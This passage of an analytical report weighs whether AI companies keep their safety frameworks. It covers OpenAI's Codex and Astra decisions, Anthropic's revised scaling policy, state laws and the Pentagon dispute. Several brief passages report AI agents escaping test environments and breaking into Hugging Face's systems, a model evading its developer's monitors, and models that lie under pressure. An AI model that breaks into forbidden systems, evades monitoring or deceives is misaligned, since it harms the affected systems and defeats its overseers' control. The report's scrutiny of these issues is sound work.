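The researchers gave a point only if the company's own public documents showed that it met the indicator, so a zero does not mean that a company had no security. A company that runs an excellent program to catch employees who might steal its model weights, but keeps the details secret so that thieves can't plan around them, gets the same zero as a company with no program. Only one of the eight commitments asked for public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score badly.

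Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the companies made their promises in public, and that at least one company had disclosed enough to satisfy each indicator on weights, so its rivals could probably say more without helping thieves. That is a fair argument for more disclosure, but the score still doesn't measure conduct. OpenAI, for example, got no point for detecting insider threats. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions "Insider-Risk programs" in part of one sentence, which might be enough to earn the point today. But an outsider can't tell from that sentence whether OpenAI started the programs after 2024 or already had them.

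Other points were too easy to earn. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, because the promise didn't apply to them. A company with 11 points out of 30, four of them earned this way, would fall from 37 to 27 percent without those four questions. Every company also got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all sixteen belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. In effect, the researchers rewarded companies that had signed one voluntary arrangement for signing another.

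The study can't show whether the commitments had an effect, because it scored only signatories, and only once. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be another case of the selection problem. The automated part of the evidence search also went back to the start of 2023, about six months before anyone signed, so some companies may have earned points for things they did before they signed.

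A difference-in-differences study would need scores for the same companies from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed. Few such companies exist, because nearly every large American developer signed. Two exceptions, xAI and the French company Mistral, were founded in 2023 and have almost no earlier record. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report within six months what they have done, partly so that outsiders can see whether signing changed anything.

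### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence ran to June 3 and came from public sources and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

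| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July grade | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | No |

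Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03. If five experts graded each area, three of them could have caused that drop by each lowering one grade by a single step, such as from B to B-. The July edition also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which may account for some of the changes in scores. The drop in xAI's score is harder to explain in these ways, although this was also the first time xAI failed to return the survey.

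The index's experts graded companies against the experts' own idea of good practice rather than against what each company had promised. A company that promised almost nothing would fail even if it kept every promise, and one that broke some of its many promises might get a C. Companies also got some credit in the safety framework grades for signing commitments. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework but got a D- in that area, partly because they had signed other commitments and had safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, got a D.

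The institute assumes that companies' official reports are true because it has no way to check them. It also has strong views about the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". A panel with other views of the risk might well have graded differently, though that doesn't make this panel's grades wrong. An assessor has to look at models that triggered one of a company's rules to find out whether the company keeps its commitments.

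### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "in conjunction with"

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on February 5, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. For such a model, the framework requires safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means the model acting against its developers' wishes, for example by sabotaging research. The rule therefore concerns OpenAI's own use of the model as well as what customers might do with it.

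OpenAI did not claim to have met that standard. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, so it could not stop a model while it was acting. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards, but argued that it didn't need one. It wrote in a note in the card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction.

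The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore violated a California law that had required companies to follow their frameworks since January. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who said of the rule, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode's president also sat on the panel for the July index. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

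The critics' reading fits the text better, although OpenAI did not invent the condition. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. On OpenAI's reading, the cyber rule would also add little, because a separate entry on long-range autonomy already gives a misalignment report as the potential response when an autonomous model is High in any category. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written ten months before the dispute, Stein-Perlman (2025) read the rule much as the critics did, though he qualified his reading with "probably".

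OpenAI's reading still requires showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. The evidence in its system card is mixed. A US government testing center found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours, but the model solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

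Following the stricter reading might not have delayed the public release, since the rule was about internal use. But OpenAI would probably have had to restrict that use or build monitoring that could interrupt the model. When it later built a stronger monitoring system, it estimated the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. That figure is for a different system, but it suggests that OpenAI avoided a real expense by settling the ambiguity as it did.

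### Deep Think and Grok

Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that the new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

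When the group asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The company later added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

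The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. If Google ran the extra tests before the launch, it may have followed its rule and only failed to publish the results, which is more a problem of disclosure than of conduct. But Google's first answer is weak even if Deep Think did run on the older model. The rule is about increases in performance, and a mode that more than doubles a score seems to qualify whichever model it runs on.

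xAI's rule was much clearer. According to Gallagher, the framework it published in August 2025 said that the company could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. The company's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it writes and runs code than when it chats.

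In Gallagher's account, this is the clearest conflict between a rule and a release. The limit was generous, since a model could lie in nearly half of the test and still pass, yet xAI needed an exemption within a week. It could have written one into the framework beforehand. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had a dishonesty rate of 49 percent, which Gallagher calls an honesty rate, evidently by mistake. A result that close to the limit is weak evidence that the model's true rate is below it. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true rate of 50 percent would score 49 or lower about a quarter of the time.

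Numerical limits make breaches easy to spot, which is a good reason to prefer them to OpenAI's wording. However, a company can aim to stay just below them.

### Models that a framework delayed or restricted

We know about these three disputes because a watchdog was looking for breaches, so they are as biased a sample as bank loans chosen from news coverage. A fairer sample would include every major release that might have triggered a rule.

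GPT-5.3-Codex would appear on that list as a partial success. Once OpenAI treated the model as High, it added automated monitors, penalties for suspicious accounts and identity checks for people who often used the riskier cyber functions. These measures inconvenienced customers. In a deliberately difficult test, only 24 percent of the responses the main monitor flagged belonged to the categories it was meant to catch. British government testers also found a general way around the protections in about ten hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card shows that the company kept the approach for its next general-purpose model.

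GPT-6 Astra is the stronger case. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It released Astra two days later.

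OpenAI gave up training time while racing its rivals, and that sacrifice makes the case informative. It is less clear that the company followed its rule exactly. In its framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development, but it continued some work on Astra under the new controls. OpenAI might reply that on August 7 it had only failed to rule out Critical. In February, however, it had applied the safeguards for High because it couldn't rule out that level. It could also say that it had already specified the necessary safeguards, since it listed new ones in the same announcement. The framework doesn't define which safeguards would be adequate at Critical, so OpenAI could end a halt by writing the standard itself.

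The framework also doesn't fully explain the delay. Shortly before, AI agents running one of OpenAI's cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to that incident. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, describes how the company had paused internal access to another model after failures that its tests had missed, without a rating to prompt it. OpenAI also had reason to worry about government intervention, because in June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend a newly released model on national security grounds.

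OpenAI's expansion of monitoring is easier to trace to the framework. Before August 7, OpenAI required its new monitoring for training and evaluations in which its most capable models used tools. After finding that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to all internal use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes encryption of the model's weights and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI might have added these measures anyway after the Hugging Face incident, but the timing and the stated reason suggest that the rating prompted them.

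The evidence on whether the safeguards made Astra safe comes from OpenAI. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, the previous model, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into forbidden systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also reports in the system card that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. This weakens one of the safeguards the release depended on. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a result that counts against its decision to release Astra.

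OpenAI's announcements give no original release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay lasted. They also can't assume the same rule will apply to the next model, because OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework.

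## Checking whether AI safety frameworks survive revision and become law

A company that writes its own safety rules can also rewrite them, so compliance with the current version may show only that the company changed the rules it could not keep. In October 2024, after a year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. Outsiders know about the lapse only because the company disclosed it. The new version of the policy set a six-month deadline, under which a test two months late by the old rule would have been on time. Anthropic said that a short deadline leads to rushed tests, which is plausible.

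### Comparing versions clause by clause

An assessor can put two versions side by side and ask the same questions of each rule:

1. What triggers it?
2. What must the company then do?
3. Who decides whether the trigger has been reached and whether the response is good enough?
4. What excuses does the text allow?
5. Does a rival's conduct release the company?

A rule can keep its trigger but lose most of its force if "we will pause" becomes "we will publish a report". Reviewers can also compare the date of each change with the date of the company's next major release. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of people its next security standard had to stop from stealing a model, excluding all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the change hardly affected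 the risk. That may be right, but the timing gives outsiders good reason to ask whether the company could have met the original requirement.

Anthropic makes such comparisons easier than most companies do. It keeps old versions online with a log of changes, and it also posts marked-up copies for several small updates. Its website lists no marked-up copy for version 3.0, though readers would need one most for that version because it is a complete rewrite.

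### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still summed up the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment in February 2026. The table compares version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

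| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including automating entry-level AI research | Thresholds again, but for AI research a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or AI must double the pace of progress |
| Response | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Planned safety projects and regular public Risk Reports; the stronger safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |
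| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, with extra approval if the case for going ahead leans on the risks that rivals pose |
| Excuses | The board can amend the policy | The board can amend the policy, and safety goals are "not hard commitments" |
| Rivals | An exception to the rule | They determine whether Anthropic has any duty to delay |

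The extra approval comes from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that is supposed to represent the public interest in how Anthropic is run. The new version is also stricter in some other ways. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and state where it has removed information. It also keeps an earlier commitment to have an outside reviewer check, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's procedures. This review does not assess whether the models are safe.

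The last row matters most. In version 3.4, Anthropic describes its old policy as applying regardless of what other developers did. This is not quite accurate, because a footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic publicly acknowledged the danger and urged the government to act. The old policy therefore required a pause except in that case, while the new one requires a delay only under certain conditions.

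Anthropic will delay under two conditions, both of which apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' safeguards when it has strong evidence that all competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If a single competitor has merely adopted a better, affordable protection, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

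This leaves out the situation most people worry about, in which a careless rival is a few months behind. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor responsible competitors, so the policy does not require it to wait, although it remains free to. The word "all" also makes the second condition hard to meet. Suppose four rivals have such models and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to show that its safeguards work. The chance that all four can is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

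If two AI companies each promise to hold back only when the other has strong safeguards, both are bound once both have them. If neither has them, both are released, and each can truthfully report full compliance. Export credit agencies also make their restraint depend on what others do, but AI companies have no equivalent of the advance notice those agencies give. When an AI company drops a safeguard in response to a rival, part of the harm falls on the public.

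### The case for the change and the case against it

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the policy's fuller version of this argument, if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

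Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises, advocated the change. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky has also argued that people should judge each revision on its merits instead of presuming it is bad. He had earlier complained that the old rules put heavy pressure on staff to find models below the threshold, which supports his argument.

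The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous, and treats this as a question of trust. In effect, Anthropic gained a reputation from this promise before having to do much to keep it.

 

Amodei (2026) gives some support for that reading, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. If the promise to pause was one of those practices, it helped the company hire for more than two years, and Anthropic then dropped it, apparently without ever having had to pause. Anthropic could also have foreseen the competitive problem, since it already had rivals in 2023. Banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance shortly before a stricter rule took effect raise similar doubts.

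On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and that the organizers also cited the February revision. By November 24, the Center had counted more than 1,000 signatories, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The signatures show that distrust is widespread, but not whether the old promise would have made the world safer.

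### A threshold that Anthropic said it had met

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the new policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

The threshold requires "double the rate of progress", or two years' progress in one. If developers gain a factor of three from more computing power and another factor of three from better methods, a normal year brings a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate would make that 81-fold (9 × 9). In July Anthropic had specified that AI's contribution doesn't count if it only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI but stays at ninefold with it. AI has then doubled the rate compared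 with what it would have been, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met.

That July revision made the threshold harder to cross, and Anthropic still declared four months later that the threshold had been met. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company reports danger more readily when the report doesn't force it to stop. But securities law may have done more than the framework to make Anthropic disclose the finding. Companies selling shares have strong legal reasons to tell investors about risks, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

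The evidence was close. METR reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from the unredacted figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, which it thought the public version understated. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Outsiders can't check the November finding in the same way, because it depends on forecasts Anthropic has not published.

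Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks of its models' behavior, and better internal testing of its safeguards. In October, Anthropic had already reported completing a related goal, which it set and assessed itself, ahead of a January 2027 target. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the goal as developing an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards that matched the results of outside bug bounty hunters.

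None of these duties requires a pause, but Anthropic slowed down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company postponed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the models' weights better and improve their alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

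Anthropic's costly delay, which no rule required, suggests that its caution doesn't depend entirely on the text of its policy, but it doesn't show that the old promise was unnecessary. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can decide alone when to end it. It was also under pressure from critics, employees and new shareholders, and some of that pressure may fade.

### Revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

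Other companies have also made their safeguards depend on rivals. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The announcement is the most useful condition because outsiders can see whether OpenAI makes one. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category of danger, which narrowed the range of risks that could trigger its requirements.

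Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A third version that September covered more risks, including harmful manipulation. A framework can therefore cover more risks without making firmer commitments.

Under Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, a model reaches the highest level of risk only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model is arguably not unique, so the duty to stop development never arises. Anyone comparing the framework with a later version should check whether the word "uniquely" is still there.

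### What three laws add

California's SB 53 made safety frameworks a legal duty in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is much the same. The European Union's code of practice remains voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory.

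| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must publish | Their framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Their framework | Summaries where needed; the fuller documents go to the Commission |
| What they must follow | Their own framework | Their own framework | The Act's duties to assess and reduce severe risks |
| Who checks | The state attorney general | The state attorney general and a new state office | The European Commission |
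| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Companies must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's law forbids materially misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework. A company can make material changes to its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

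For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, a fine of 3 percent of turnover is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes and $600 million in about 11 days. If following a rule would delay an important product by even a day, the company is unlikely to comply just to avoid a $1 million fine.

These are maximum fines, and their deterrent effect also depends on the chance of having to pay. California could count several violations in one episode, and a public finding that a company misled people about safety could do more damage than the fine. But the European penalty is large enough to matter even if the company thinks enforcement is unlikely, since a 10 percent chance of a $600 million fine has an expected cost of $60 million.

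### Which document the law enforces

When a law requires a company to follow "its framework", it may be unclear which document that is. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says in version 3.4 that it addresses laws such as SB 53 "in separate compliance frameworks". It published one for California, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025.

The two documents are separate for an innocent reason: SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by specific numbers of casualties and amounts of damage, while the company's own policy defines it more loosely. But because they are separate, the company may not be breaking the law if it breaks a promise in its better-known voluntary policy. An assessor should apply the five questions to both documents and note any promise that appears only in the voluntary one.

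Legal force can also discourage companies from promising much. CPP Investments dropped its net-zero target after Canada made unsupported environmental claims riskier, and a law that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them the same reason to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The timing alone is weak evidence that the law caused the change, because the company gave a different reason and had already put its legal commitments in another document.

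### Enforcement so far

Neither American law has yet led to a well-known penalty. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex is still the best-known test of SB 53. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws and "no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks after Amodei first called in September for a slowdown.

Europe may move first. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are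 right, the largest fine available would not apply to some of the most worrying incidents.

The American state laws also face opposition in Washington. A budget bill included a ban on state AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, the companies' frameworks would become purely voluntary again. Researchers could then get an unusually good measure of the law's effect by checking which companies kept publishing and following their frameworks.

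### Did voluntary frameworks help the law or weaken it?

GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The claim is convincing for the two state laws, which require companies to write and follow the kind of document that several had already published. Legislators could point to working examples, and companies could hardly call the idea impossible. The claim is less convincing for the text of the EU Act, because negotiators agreed on its main terms in December 2023, when hardly any company had a framework. The frameworks' influence is easier to see in the code of practice, which experts drafted later.

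The opposite complaint is that lawmakers copied a low standard. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature originally approved a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version has fines a tenth as large and is much closer to California's law.

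The frameworks probably made it easier to pass some law, and that law mostly requires what leading companies had already said they would do. It is harder to show that the frameworks lowered the standard. Legislators in both states voted for stricter rules when several frameworks already existed, and governors resisted those rules under heavy lobbying. Without the frameworks, the states might have passed a stronger law or none at all.

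A law that copies existing practice can still do some good, because it makes companies without a published framework publish one and prevents the others from quietly taking theirs down. But if the state only enforces what a company writes in its framework, the company can still revise the framework to commit to less.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's November essay asks Congress for more than this, proposing five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block training or releases, and companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as wanting federal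 law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could go further in most areas.

This fits the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise. If a company would lose too much by stopping alone, it should want a law that makes everyone stop together. The law Anthropic wants would make it wait four to six times as long as the 14 days it has adopted as an experiment.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs while firms making small custom models can't. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.05 percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and 20 percent at one with $50 million.

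The objection is strong against a law that covers every model but much weaker against one that covers only frontier models. Under SB 53's revenue threshold, the smallest company facing the main duties would pay at most 2 percent of its sales in this example. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. But an exemption could leave out small models that anyone can download and modify, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too.

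Large companies could still benefit from a waiting period in a way that Sacks's argument about fixed costs doesn't cover. A waiting period that applies equally to everyone makes it harder for a company in second place to catch up, which helps whichever company is ahead when the law takes effect. This is a reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the details, though it doesn't make the waiting period a bad idea. Commentators on both the right and the left have made this point. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, calls big business the "father of the regulations", and Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

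A legislator can test any clause by asking what it would have forced the company sponsoring it to do differently over the past year. The 60-to-90-day wait passes this test, because Anthropic had no such rule until it adopted its 14-day version. Requiring companies to host outside evaluators would change less at Anthropic, which already does so, than at a rival that does not.

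## Judging AI commitments when the state is owner, customer or regulator

Besides fining an AI company, a government can own it, stop buying from it or order it to withdraw a product. Any of these can make the company keep a safety promise or abandon it. When a company holds back, an assessor therefore has to separate the effect of the company's own rule from the effects of state pressure and commercial interest. To help do this, the assessor can check whether the rule existed before the dispute, whether the company acted before or after an official asked, and what a rival without the rule did.

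### Two developers in Abu Dhabi and one in Beijing

Three state-linked developers signed the 2024 Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework.

| Developer | Link to a state | Published framework |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates; Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala is a shareholder | Yes, since February 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Research centre of the Abu Dhabi government | Not among the twelve that METR counted in December 2025 |
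| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Investors include funds of several Chinese city governments | None by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute |

G42's framework sets thresholds for how much a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, answers to the same government but had published nothing comparable, so ownership can't explain the difference.

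A better explanation is that G42 needs American approval. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024 under an assurance agreement backed by the US and UAE governments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. A published framework helps a company in that position look trustworthy, much as the Santiago Principles helped sovereign funds that wanted access to foreign markets. Z.ai had less to gain because the United States put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and a safety document was unlikely to get it removed.

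The American conditions are also the most serious outside check on G42, but they cover who can use the chips and where they end up, and don't establish whether G42 tests its models as its framework says. Z.ai faces a check at home. Chinese rules require public AI services to pass a security assessment and register, though that process is largely about political content.

The institute in Abu Dhabi could argue that the Seoul text doesn't cover its Falcon models, because the text applies to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and Falcon has generally been well behind. But the institute knew what kind of models it made when it signed. G42 deserves limited credit for its framework, because its own models have probably never come near the thresholds. There is therefore no known case in which the framework required G42 to give anything up.

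### Sovereign funds as shareholders

Gulf and Asian state funds have also invested in American AI companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company founded by Mubadala and G42, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and Qatar's fund is another Anthropic investor. Most of these stakes are small, and their exact sizes are private. A prospectus for an American share offering must name holders of more than 5 percent, but it can leave out smaller ones.

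No sovereign fund appears to have said publicly that it made an investment in an AI company conditional on safety terms. Private contracts could contain such terms, so the lack of public statements is only weak evidence that none exist. Norway's fund, which owns shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, has come closest to asking for them. In 2023 it published expectations that company boards take responsibility for AI risks. These expectations give the fund a reason to vote against directors, but they aren't a condition of investing.

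Funds have little financial reason to go further, because a safety rule that delays a model also delays the income from it. The Santiago Principles also put returns first. The companies have been more reluctant than the funds. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei acknowledged that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. Commercial interest evidently outweighed this moral concern, which no written rule protected.

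### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon

In January 2024 OpenAI deleted the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. In November Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies, and Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to them through Palantir, a defense contractor. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. That July the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

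State demand and commercial interest both encouraged this shift, and the old bans did little to prevent it. Each company edited its own policy, so none had to break a rule.

Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of February 27 and threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic refused the day before the deadline.

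President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation. The dispute was still affecting government work in June, when Nextgov reported that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model.

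The $200 million contract alone was a modest loss for Anthropic, at most 1.4 percent of its annual revenue of about $14 billion at the time. The designation was a much greater threat because it could drive away other companies that work for the Pentagon. Anthropic's executives told the court that the damage in 2026 could range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion, though these are a plaintiff's estimates.

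OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism, it tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. The main question is whether a limit applies independently of the law. If a contract forbids only what the law forbids, the supplier gives up nothing by signing it, and the limit disappears if the law changes. Anthropic wanted its two limits to apply regardless of what the law allowed.

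### Did the limit bind?

Anthropic's code changed its behavior, by the definition used for other codes. The company accepted consequences it could have avoided by deleting two clauses, as its rivals had deleted broader ones. The rule predated the ultimatum, and the state was pressing Anthropic to drop it.

Commercial interest is harder to rule out. Downloads of Claude's app rose sharply after the refusal, and giving in would have hurt a company that recruits on its reputation for responsibility. But Anthropic could not have known that new customers would make up for such a designation, and its rivals, which also compete for staff and users, chose differently. The company's convictions probably explain much of its decision.

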